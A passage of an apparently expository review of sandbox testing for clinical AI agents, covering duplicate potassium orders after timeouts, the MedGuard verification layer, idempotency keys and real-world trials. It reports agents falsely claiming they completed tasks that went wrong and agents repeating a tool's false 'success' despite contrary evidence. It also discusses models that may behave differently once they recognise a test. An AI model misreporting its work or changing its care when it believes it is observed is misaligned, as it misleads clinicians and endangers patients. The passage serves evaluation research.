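| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats the order at once | Two orders, 60 mEq in total | One order, 30 mEq |
| Does nothing more | One order, 30 mEq | No order |
| Searches for the order, and repeats it only if the search finds none | One order, 30 mEq | One order, 30 mEq |

An agent that always repeats the order after a timeout would get a perfect score on a test with only uncommitted timeouts, where the server has not stored the original order. The same agent would double the potassium dose whenever the server has stored it. An agent that never repeats the order is right only in this second case. The tester needs both versions, with identical messages, to find out whether the agent checks for a stored order before repeating it.

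Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning created 51 duplicates in the 60 committed timeouts under an ordinary retry policy, and five with no special policy. There were no duplicates in the uncommitted version, as expected from the table. The lower count with no special policy doesn't show that the model usually checked the record, since an agent that gives up after an error also avoids duplicates. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini created no duplicates without protection, but both were poor at completing the tasks.

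### A checking layer and its side effects

MedGuard, which Zhan and colleagues built alongside the benchmark, is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent requests an observation such as a potassium level, the program fetches the official record, follows it across several pages if necessary, and checks the patient and the status of each result. It handles an order in four steps:

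1. Before sending the order, search for equivalent orders already in the record.
2. Send the order.
3. If the outcome is unclear, repeat the search and compare the two lists.
4. If there is exactly one new equivalent order, treat it as stored. If there is none, send the order once more. If there are several, or the search fails, leave the outcome open.

With MedGuard, none of the nine configurations created a duplicate after a committed timeout. On tasks each configuration had solved without faults, MedGuard raised safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning gained the most. Its success rate across all assigned faults rose from 44.8% to 88.6%, about the same as its 87.8% without faults.

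Written advice helped much less. In a later experiment with four models, some agents received a checklist for verifying the patient, the evidence and the outcome of each order. The checklist raised Ministral 3 8B's success rate under faults from 49% to 60% but slightly lowered the rates of Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B. With MedGuard, the three models reached 79%, 72% and 92%. For the fourth model, Llama, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist. Having a program run the check every time seems more dependable than instructing the agent to do it, at least for small models.

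The results are less favourable when measured by the number of unsafe records. The next table covers the 202 faults in tasks that required a change to the record, for the five configurations with published counts. The success figures cover all 806 faults.

| Model | Success without MedGuard | Success with MedGuard | Unsafe records without MedGuard | Unsafe records with MedGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
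| Gemma 3 12B | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |

For Phi-4-mini, success doubled, but unsafe records more than tripled. This may be because MedGuard repairs failed lookups, so more runs get far enough for a weak model to write the wrong order. A hospital that looked only at the success rate would miss the increase in unsafe records, which also occurred for two of the stronger configurations, including Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning.

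An agent can also fail by not acting when it should. In an extension that used patient data from another source, MedGuard reduced Qwen3.5-9B's unsafe records from 12 to zero in 435 faulted runs that required an action, partly because the agent often never placed the order. The model's success rate also fell, from 481 to 297 of 732 runs with faults and from 125 to 69 of 138 runs without them.

Zhan and colleagues traced this to MedGuard's error messages. When the agent sent a badly formed search, the original tool returned details of the faulty argument. MedGuard replaced them with a general message that verification had failed, and the agent kept sending invalid searches. This pattern appeared in all 290 pairs of runs in which the agent succeeded without MedGuard and failed with it. Zhan and colleagues didn't test a corrected version, so the explanation is likely but unconfirmed. It is also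 relevant to a remedy from Jiang and Tang, who reduce pressure by having a separate model call condense error logs before the planning model receives them. These summaries have to keep the details the agent needs to correct its request.

The timing of a fault can also make a protective program look better than it is. MedGuard runs some searches before the agent's own call goes through, so a one-time error may hit one of those searches instead of the agent's call. When Zhan and colleagues made the agent's call fail instead, GPT-OSS-20B did 2.75 points worse with MedGuard than without it (95% interval 0.76 to 4.98). A tester should therefore specify which call fails and record whether the agent received the error.

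### Orders that appear later

MedGuard's rule for orders relies on two assumptions, that a stored order shows up in the next search and that nobody else is writing to the record. Zhan and colleagues tested both. When the server stored the order but hid it from the next search, all four models they tested failed in all 60 runs. The rule makes this failure almost unavoidable, because the program finds no new order, treats the order as never stored, and sends it again.

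When a second writer added an equivalent order, GPT-OSS-20B's successful runs rose from 3 to 60 out of 120, so half still failed. If a doctor orders potassium at the same time as the agent, MedGuard can mistake the doctor's order for the agent's.

An order that is still on its way is even harder to handle. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in a deterministic sandbox with six services, including billing, email and software deployment. Sometimes a request timed out but took effect 90 simulated seconds later, and sometimes the network delivered a request twice although the agent had sent it once. The table gives the results for the leading models, which were told to do everything exactly once.

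| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
| --- | --- |
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It timed out and took effect later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

In the first case, leading models almost always checked before retrying, so the small models in MedToolFault are a poor guide to how the best agents handle it. Weaker models in Li's test still created duplicates in 18% of runs of this case. Even the leading models often failed in the other two cases. If a request takes effect later, a check right after the timeout finds nothing. If the network delivers a request twice, the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

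Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the second case without more information. Suppose an agent sends an order at time 0 and gets a timeout. The order is either lost or takes effect after a delay δ. Any search the agent makes before the order becomes visible returns the same result either way. If the agent completes the task within time *T* when the order is lost, it must have resent the order by then. If δ is longer than *T* plus any delay in the search results, the agent sees the same information when the order is only delayed, so it resends the order then too. The patient ends up with two orders once the original takes effect.

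A guaranteed maximum delay would solve the problem. If the record system guaranteed that every order takes effect or disappears within 90 seconds, and that search results are at most 120 seconds out of date, the agent could wait three and a half minutes, search once and act on the result. Li points out that few services publish such limits.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request with each key and returns the original result for any repeat, so the agent can safely retry with the same key. When Li allowed keys on every write, agents used them in 98% of runs and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it before retrying.

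The agent's final message would rarely have revealed these errors, because the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. Li's grader found the duplicates because it kept a list of everything the services had done. It also counted a duplicate that the agent later cancelled, which a grader that checks only the final record might miss. Cancelled duplicates could matter for drug orders, because a nurse might give the second dose before the agent cancels the order.

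### Did the agent ignore the evidence?

A tool can also return "success" but change nothing, which is the reverse of a committed timeout. MedAgentBench's original harness does this with every order. If the agent then tells the doctor it has ordered the potassium, it is repeating the tool's false report. Before concluding that the agent ignored contrary evidence, a tester has to check whether the agent had seen any.

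He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, make this distinction precise with two moments in a run:

- Evidence arrives at the first step by which the agent has received enough information to contradict the false fact. The information has to come from a source at least as reliable as the faulty one, and it has to concern the same item.
- First use is the first message or action after the fault that depends on the fact in question. A search that only checks the fact doesn't count.

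A tester can say that the agent relied on false information despite contrary evidence only if the evidence arrived before the agent first used the information. Evidence is defined strictly, so a shop's list of available products, for example, counts as evidence against a wrong entry in an order only once the agent knows which product the order refers to.

One of their examples uses the airline tasks of τ-bench. A customer asks to change a flight. The tool returns "success", but the harness has blocked the update, so the booking is unchanged. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed and then opens the booking. In another, the agent opens the booking first and receives the old flight details, but still tells the customer that the flight has been changed. Both messages are false, but only the second agent had evidence of that when it sent the message.

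He and colleagues ran this fault with five models and could classify 141 runs. The table's breakdown follows from their published figures.

| When the unchanged booking reached the agent | Runs | Runs that relied on the false "success" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

Agents relied on the false message in 101 runs, or 72%. In 44 of those runs they eventually received evidence against it, 17 times before relying on it and 27 times only afterwards. Agents therefore ignored contradicting evidence in 17 of the 57 runs where this was possible, and it would be badly wrong to report that they did so in 72% of runs.

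The models differed widely in how they reached these totals. GPT-5.6 Luna opened the booking before using the result in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false message once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never opened the booking in 30 runs and relied on the message every time. At least 13 of the 17 runs that went against the evidence came from the smaller DeepSeek Flash. The two DeepSeek models need different fixes, because V4 Pro didn't check the booking, while Flash often checked it and then disregarded what it found.

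How tools are presented can affect whether an agent checks at all. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that had prompted agents to read the booking again. The number of runs in which agents made this check fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and in those 18 the evidence never arrived before the agent first used the false message. All 115 runs relied on that message, up from 76 with the cue. Developers who can change the wording of a tool's reply could therefore try adding a similar cue with little effort, although this result comes from one cue in one airline simulation.

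An agent can have evidence of an error and still not use it. In another test, the harness moved a return flight to a date before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same reply, but the agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs. A clinical equivalent might be a discharge date earlier than the admission date. Agents may need an explicit check for such contradictions, since reading the record again would only return the same two dates.

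In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent got the evidence late, it had dropped the false claim by the end, while 14 of the 17 agents that had seen the evidence beforehand still maintained it. He et al. distinguish three outcomes that people often group together as "recovery": avoiding the error, withdrawing the claim later, and undoing its effects. An agent that falsely reports a potassium order and then corrects itself has only withdrawn the claim, and the patient still has no potassium if the doctor left the ward before the correction.

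Automatic log reading is not enough to find the exact step where an agent first relies on wrong information. Two methods based on language models identified that step in only about half of the runs, even though both had received a description of the fault. Human reviewers who located the step agreed on it in 84 of 86 cases. The narrow tools described in the previous section should make this easier. In a potassium test, for example, evidence that an order is missing can come only from a search for orders, so a program can find that evidence by the tool's name.

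The agent can do that search only if the test provides a tool for it. He et al. included a fault in their benchmark only after showing that some permitted sequence of tool calls would reveal the truth before the agent first used the false information. The four-tool potassium test has no tool for searching orders, so a false "created" message would not meet that requirement.

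## What does a sandbox result leave unknown about a system in use?

An agent could handle all these faults and still do badly on a ward. In the sandbox, patient P1's potassium level stays at 3.2 however long the agent takes to act. On a ward, it might drop to 2.8 while the agent works, or a nurse might have given a dose that nobody has recorded yet. These differences can make a sandbox score too high or too low, and a hospital needs to know which before relying on it.

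### Seven differences and how they bias a score

| In the sandbox | Why the score may be too high | Why it may be too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient's condition never changes | Slow care does no harm | No later result arrives to correct a wrong first impression |
| Tools reply at once | The agent never has to act while a result is pending | Staff get no time to step in |
| Nobody else writes to the record | No colleague's order can clash with the agent's | No pharmacist cancels a wrong order |
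| Codes are standard and the agent has full access | The agent meets no local codes or refused requests | No access limit blocks a harmful order |
| No clinician reviews the agent's work | Nobody approves a bad order or rejects a good one | Nobody catches an error |
| The model may have trained on the cases | It may remember the answers | Rarely a reason |
| The model may recognise a test | It may take more care than it would with a real patient | It may take less care because the orders seem harmless |

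An unchanging patient is a bigger limitation for some tasks than for others. A referral letter can usually wait ten minutes, but treatment for dangerously low blood sugar can't. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) point out that two earlier studies of diagnostic AI assume a stable patient, no penalty for delay and no wait for test results. One study tested Google's AMIE system in conversation, and the other used 304 difficult journal cases.

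To drop these assumptions, Meincke and colleagues connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a commercial simulator for training and testing clinicians. The agent used the same interface as human users, including images and sound, while the simulated patient's condition changed. It treated pneumonia, stroke, heart failure and low blood sugar. Compared with more than 14,000 runs by medical students, it matched or exceeded the students in case completion, speed and diagnostic accuracy, though it communicated less with the patient. An agent can therefore perform well under time pressure, at least in some cases. But four cases are a small sample, and medical students are a low standard for comparison.

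Other people's changes to the record are more clearly a problem, since MedGuard's rule for retrying orders failed when a stored order was slow to appear or a second writer was active. A sandbox with only standard codes also tends to inflate scores, because it leaves out problems like the missed respiratory rate in FHIR-AgentBench.

A sandbox score can be too high or too low if the agent has different permissions in the hospital. For example, its hospital account might let it draft drug orders but not sign them. An agent developed with full access may then tell the doctor that it has placed an order when it has only saved a draft. The same restriction would also stop a wrong dose from reaching the pharmacy.

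The effect of clinicians is the hardest to predict. A doctor who reviews a proposed order may correct it, approve it without checking or replace it with a worse one. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, cite randomised trials in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' clinical reasoning, even though the model did better at diagnosis on its own. A hospital therefore can't use the agent's score to predict how well a doctor and the agent will do together.

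### A simulated emergency department

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, 2026) is probably the most ambitious attempt so far to close some of these gaps inside a sandbox. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues built an agent called MIRA and gave it whole emergency department visits to manage. They used the records of 574 patients treated at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Each patient had one of eight main diagnoses, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or pancreatic cancer.

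A language model played the patient and answered questions from the documented history. MIRA had 11 tools for tasks such as ordering tests, prescribing drugs, scheduling operations and admitting the patient. A local FHIR server received its requests and returned results from the original record. The software also sensibly prevented MIRA from choosing a test code that didn't exist, but a hospital would need the same safeguard for the results to apply there.

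MIRA made the right diagnosis in 88.9% of the 574 cases, with accuracy ranging from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis. On the 311 cases that doctors also worked through under the same conditions, MIRA's accuracy was 87.8%. A group of four board-certified physicians reached 78.1%, and a mixed group of four residents and two board-certified physicians reached 71.1%.

MIRA also requested about 51% of the blood tests in the original records, compared with 28% for the board-certified physicians. Some of its advantage may come from having more information.

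The choice of cases makes the doctors' 78.1% hard to interpret. Ferber and colleagues kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis corresponded to the final one, so the doctors who originally treated them had identified the main problem early in every case. Doctors who could examine the patient would probably score higher than 78.1% on such cases. The comparison therefore shows that MIRA was better than these doctors at using this interface, not that it would outperform them at the bedside.

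### The dispute over "N/A"

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the replies as a *Peer Review File*. The file has the same title, corresponding author and 574 cases as the paper, but the agent is named AIDOC there. That name changed after a referee pointed out that a radiology company already used it.

One referee objected that the system returned "N/A" whenever the agent requested a test that the original doctors had not performed. The referee also called the environment static and sanitised, with no shortage of resources and little ambiguity in the data, and proposed that a clinician secretly play the part of the record system, adding realistic delays and supplying results for tests missing from the record.

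In their reply, Ferber and colleagues defended "N/A" as a safeguard. They argued that the alternative was to let a language model invent a plausible result. For a patient who takes 26 drugs, that result would have to reflect the effects and interactions of all the drugs, and a small error could influence every later decision. They compared "N/A" to a broken laboratory machine or an unavailable ultrasound, which also force a doctor to proceed without the result. They considered the proposed experiment a separate study.

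They were right about invented results, as AgentClinic's incomplete blood count showed. But the comparison with a broken machine is weaker, because machines break for reasons unrelated to the patient's illness, while doctors order tests because they suspect something. If an abdominal scan exists and a chest scan returns "N/A", the agent has learned where the original doctors thought the problem was.

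If the list of available tests gives clues to the diagnosis, all the accuracy figures could be too high, including the doctors'. The clues might help MIRA more, since it requested more tests. A tester could measure the effect by giving the agent only the list, without the test results, and asking for a diagnosis. If the agent does much better than guessing, the list contains such clues.

The replies on timing are less convincing. Ferber and colleagues noted that results arrive only after the agent orders them and that the server adds natural delays of several seconds. But a delay of seconds does not test whether an agent would start treatment while waiting two days for a blood culture.

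Another referee argued that the simulated patient was a "perfect historian", because its answers came from a discharge summary that a doctor had written afterwards. In response, Ferber and colleagues rephrased 622 questions and found that the patient gave consistent answers 99.4% of the time. In a separate check of 933 cases, it never revealed the diagnosis early. These checks rule out a simulator that is inconsistent or gives away the diagnosis, but they don't answer the objection, because a frightened patient in pain may well give two different answers to the same question.

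### Cases the model may have seen before

The records came from MIMIC-IV, a database that researchers can use after registering. At a referee's request, the published paper warns that the model might have trained on this database. It calls such overlap unlikely but says that the results could be an upper bound on performance.

The paper does not measure overlap, which would affect the comparison with doctors even more than the score itself because only the agent could benefit. The memorised table and column names in EHR-ChatQA would help an agent much less than a patient's diagnosis would, but they are direct evidence that material from public hospital databases can end up in a model.

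A tester could run the agent on records that have never left the hospital, though any fall in the score might also come from different patients or local codes. A clearer test is to change a fact that determines the answer. For example, if the public version of a task gives a potassium level of 3.2, the tester could change it to 3.0, which raises the correct dose from 30 to 50 mEq. An agent that looks up the new level but still orders 30 may be recalling the old answer. A calculation error could also produce 30, so the tester should look for this pattern across many altered tasks.

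### Models that recognise a test

A model might also detect that it is being tested. Sandboxes contain many clues, such as invented names, a date that never changes and requests written in a benchmark's typical style. If the model then acts more carefully, its score will overstate how carefully it would act on a ward. It could also act less carefully, for example by skipping an allergy check because the order is not real. It is unclear how often either happens with clinical agents.

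An agent may write in its reasoning that it appears to be in a test. Such a remark is useful evidence that it noticed, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it did not. A tester could learn more by building two versions of the same task, one obviously artificial and one with realistic names, dates and messages, and counting how often the agent looks up allergies before ordering a drug in each. A difference larger than the noise floor would suggest that clues to the test affect the agent's behaviour. If there is no difference, the realistic version may still contain clues that the tester missed.

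### What does a failure in the sandbox predict?

If the grader is right, one failed run shows that an agent can fail in a particular way. Whether the failure matters in use depends on whether the hospital's software can create the same conditions. For example, MedAgentBench wrongly reported some orders as successful. An agent's failure to correct those orders is weak evidence about what it would do after a real error message.

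The number of errors that reach patients depends on three quantities:

errors = (orders that meet the fault) × (chance that the agent fails) × (chance that nobody catches it)

Suppose that once in every 2,000 orders, a record system stores the order but returns a timeout, and the agent repeats the order in 60% of these cases. In 10,000 orders, this fault occurs about five times and causes three duplicates. If pharmacists catch two of the three, one reaches a patient.

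The sandbox measures only how often the agent fails when the fault occurs, which is 60% here. The hospital's server logs can show how often the fault occurs, and pharmacy records may show how often staff catch duplicate orders. A high failure rate in a fault test may therefore lead to very few errors in practice if the fault is rare or staff catch most duplicates, while a modest failure rate under a common condition can cause many.

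### What do 300 runs without a failure show?

Now suppose that an agent completes 300 runs without an error. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test does not rule out a failure rate of almost 1%, or about 100 wrong orders in 10,000. Lowering that limit to one wrong order in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent runs without a failure.

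The independence condition is hard to meet. The 300 tasks in Jiang and colleagues' MedAgentBench fall into ten categories, with about 30 similar tasks in each. An agent that can apply the potassium rule will probably get most potassium tasks right, so the thirtieth success adds little evidence beyond the first few.

Statisticians describe how similar results are within a category with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the tasks' results are unrelated and 1 if the tasks all pass or fail together. The 300 runs then give about as much information as 300 / (1 + 29ρ) independent runs.

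| Correlation within a category | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

A tester can't tell from a perfect set of results which row applies, because estimating the correlation requires some failures. The tester could estimate it from a weaker agent's failures, but the stronger agent's failures might follow a different pattern.

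The limits are even wider for orders alone, because only five of the ten categories can involve a write. For the 150 tasks in those categories, the upper limit is 2% if all the tasks are independent and 45% if each category passes or fails as a block.

These limits also apply only to tasks like the ones in the test. If none of the tasks involves a child or a patient on dialysis, no number of successful runs sets a limit for such patients. Running the same 300 tasks ten times each would give a much better estimate of how reliably the agent handles those tasks, but no new information about other tasks.

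A physician reviewed MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions and no allergy conflicts. By the same calculation, the upper limit for each type of error is about 5% of patients. The review covered 468 prescriptions and found 11 with the wrong dose and 15 with the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. In a separate experiment, MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission, so the upper limit on the rate of missed admissions is between 7% and 8%.

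### Is a good score necessary?

People often describe a good test score as necessary but not sufficient for safe use. It is not sufficient because of the gaps above. It may not be necessary either, since a faulty harness can give a bad score to an agent that would be safe in a hospital.

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible example. GPT-4.1 got 1.4% of AgentClinic's exam-based cases right, while Llama 4 got 51.4%. The older GPT-4 had earlier scored 52% on AgentClinic with the same limit of 20 exchanges. On another set, based on journal cases with images, GPT-4.1 gave no diagnosis before the limit in 93.3% of cases and was right in about half of the rest.

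GPT-4.1 did much better when it only had to answer questions, coming second on a set of difficult medical questions with 28.8%, ahead of Llama 4 at 23.2%. Its AgentClinic score is therefore poor evidence of its medical knowledge. The model may have kept asking questions for too long, or the harness may have failed to recognise its answers. Without the transcripts, a reader can't tell whether the agent or the harness caused the low score.

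In the first version of the MIRA study, the test counted how many of a patient's existing drugs the agent or doctor prescribed on admission. Some doctors wrote "continue home medications", a common shorthand in emergency departments, and the grader scored it as zero matches. The doctors scored 5.1% and the agent 94.6%, but the doctors' low score was not evidence that they were unfit to prescribe. After the referee objected, Ferber and colleagues gave full credit for the shorthand. The board-certified physicians still differed from the original record in 11.5% of their decisions, which might reflect missing information or equally acceptable choices.

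A hospital can still reasonably require a good score before it considers an agent further, because accepting a dangerous agent can kill patients, which is worse than the time and money lost by rejecting a good one. But a low score doesn't prove that an agent is unsafe. Before rejecting it, the hospital should read some of the failed runs and have a clinician try the same tasks with the same tools.

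### Difficult conversations

Sandbox tasks usually begin with a clear request. *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when patients are anxious, change the subject or mention an emergency. The agents took patients' histories in conversation and had no tools for working with patient records, so the results cover only one part of a clinical agent's work.

Lim and colleagues started from possible hazards instead of typical tasks. Developers, a clinician and a safety specialist listed 17 kinds of patient input, the safe response to each, and 40 ways a response could become dangerous. This resembles the risk analysis that medical device makers carry out under the international standard ISO 14971. For the experiment, the team chose 14 hazards and ten clinical settings. They tested five models three times on each combination, which gave 2,100 conversations.

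Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 69% of its conversations judged safe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64% and GPT-4o 61%. Averaged over all five models, including the very small Llama 3 8B, only 18% of conversations were safe when the patient described an emergency within the agent's remit, and 33% were safe when the emergency was outside it. A test with only routine requests could miss this weakness.

However, the scores are probably too low, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which graded the conversations, was too strict in an earlier check. On 240 written examples, it caught 99.9% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones. If the same error rates held in the main experiment, a flawless agent would score about 84%. The best model's score of 69% would correspond to about 82% of conversations being safe, and the 18% score for emergencies to only about 21%. Gemini also graded its own conversations,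 which may have raised its score.

In the study, thirteen members of the public compared four pairs of conversations, each with one real consultation and one generated by a language model. In three of the four pairs, most people thought the generated one was more realistic. How realistic a conversation seems to a reader is therefore a poor guide to how closely a simulator matches real patients.

### Real prescriptions in the NHS

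Tests on real patient data are still uncommon. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 761 evaluations of medical language models, only 5% of which used such data. Their own review found scores of 84–90% on exam-style benchmarks and 45–69% on benchmarks closer to practice. This difference doesn't measure how much performance drops in practice, because the benchmarks contain different tasks. The figures also include MedAgentBench's original score, not the higher one from the revised scaffold.

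*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail what real records add. The study used National Health Service records from north-west England. The model, gpt-oss-120b, received each patient's coded history and had to identify unsafe prescribing and propose a remedy. It had no tools or doctors' notes. A clinician with expertise in medication safety then reviewed its output for 277 patients.

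The model was very good at detecting whether a patient had a problem, but much less reliable at identifying the problem and its remedy. It flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem, and correctly cleared 59 of the 71 others. It identified every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients, and also proposed the right remedy for 71 of those 121. Its output was therefore fully right for 34% of the patients who had a problem and, counting the 59 it correctly cleared, for 130 of all 277 patients (46.9%).

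Normand and colleagues sorted the 178 failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too much confidence when information was missing | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate, an immune-suppressing drug, without asking a specialist |
| Applying a guideline without considering the patient | 49 | Advised restarting four heart drugs that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
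| Misunderstanding how British healthcare works | 30 | Treated two strengths of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as a duplicate, although the intended dose required both |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Claimed that a brand of heart drug contained an opioid |
| The right aim by an unsafe route | 23 | Advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

A sandbox could include any of these cases, but only if its designer thought of them. The ramipril patient needed 3.75 mg a day, which no single tablet provides, so two prescriptions were correct. A designer testing for duplicate orders might easily mark the second prescription as an error. Tools would help with some of the failures. A drug database could correct the facts about the heart drug, but only 14% of failures were factual. A tool for requesting more information might prevent some of the overconfident advice, if the model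 used it.

Normand and colleagues deliberately selected many complex cases, so the 46.9% is not an estimate for ordinary patients. In the clinical review, 92% of the failures were rated as likely to cause no harm or mild harm if staff followed the advice without checking it, and one was rated as potentially severe.

The clinician saw the model's output before deciding whether it was right, which may have encouraged agreement. Normand and colleagues tried to measure this. They estimated that repeated runs of the model would agree with its original verdicts 87.8% of the time, while the clinician agreed 95.7% of the time. They treat the difference of 7.9 percentage points as the minimum effect of seeing the output first.

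A clinician can agree with a model more often than the model agrees with itself without being biased by its output. Suppose each run has an independent 90% chance of giving the right verdict. Two runs then agree 82% of the time, but a clinician who always knows the right verdict agrees with 90% of runs. Bias is still a reasonable concern for any hospital that relies on a doctor's approval as a safety check. To measure it properly, some clinicians would have to judge the same patients without seeing the model's output.

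### From silent running to live use

A hospital can get closer to practice in stages:

| Stage | What it adds | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past records | Real patients and local habits | The effect of delay and of the agent's own actions |
| Silent mode | Live data, outages and changes by other staff | How staff respond and what the agent's orders would do |
| Supervised use | Corrections, over-trust and effects on workload | Whether patients do better than they would have otherwise |
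| Randomised trial | A fair comparison with care without the agent | Rare harms, and results in other hospitals |

In silent mode, the agent works on current patients, but staff don't see its output and none of its orders take effect. The hospital compares its proposed orders with what clinicians did. Silent mode removes many of the clues that could reveal a test, and the model can't have trained on events that have just happened.

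Silent mode has the same weakness as recorded replies, though, because the agent's own orders never appear in the record. Saving them in a separate copy of the record would fix that, but the patient's next potassium level would still reflect the doctor's treatment instead of the agent's. Silent mode therefore works better for single decisions than for a course of treatment.

Published tests with working clinicians have mostly involved reading and summarising records, where a person can check the result before acting. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Milazzo and Vemulapalli, 2026) evaluated a tool that searches a patient's record and links each claim in its answer to the original entry. The randomised trial had 20 participants from seven specialties and 200 structured cases. Each participant worked under both conditions, a crossover design that reduces the effect of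 differences between clinicians. Assessors did not know which condition had produced each result. Prepared cases make the comparison fair but leave out the interruptions of a normal shift.

In a Stanford pilot conducted during ordinary hospital work, 11 physicians used an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks to draft summaries of patients' hospital stays, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The summaries had a low potential for harm, and the physicians reported less burnout and modest time savings. The burnout finding is tentative because only 11 physicians took part. The agent wrote text for a doctor to review, so the pilot provides little evidence about an agent that places drug orders.

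Normand and colleagues describe a much larger study in 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. An assistant based on GPT-4o worked within the record system and warned clinicians about possible mistakes, but placed no orders itself. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no case in which the assistant's advice caused harm. Differences in what patients reported afterwards were small and not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether fewer errors led to better health over that period.

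Regulators had little experience with such systems until recently. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,016 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised, none of which used a large language model as of 2024.
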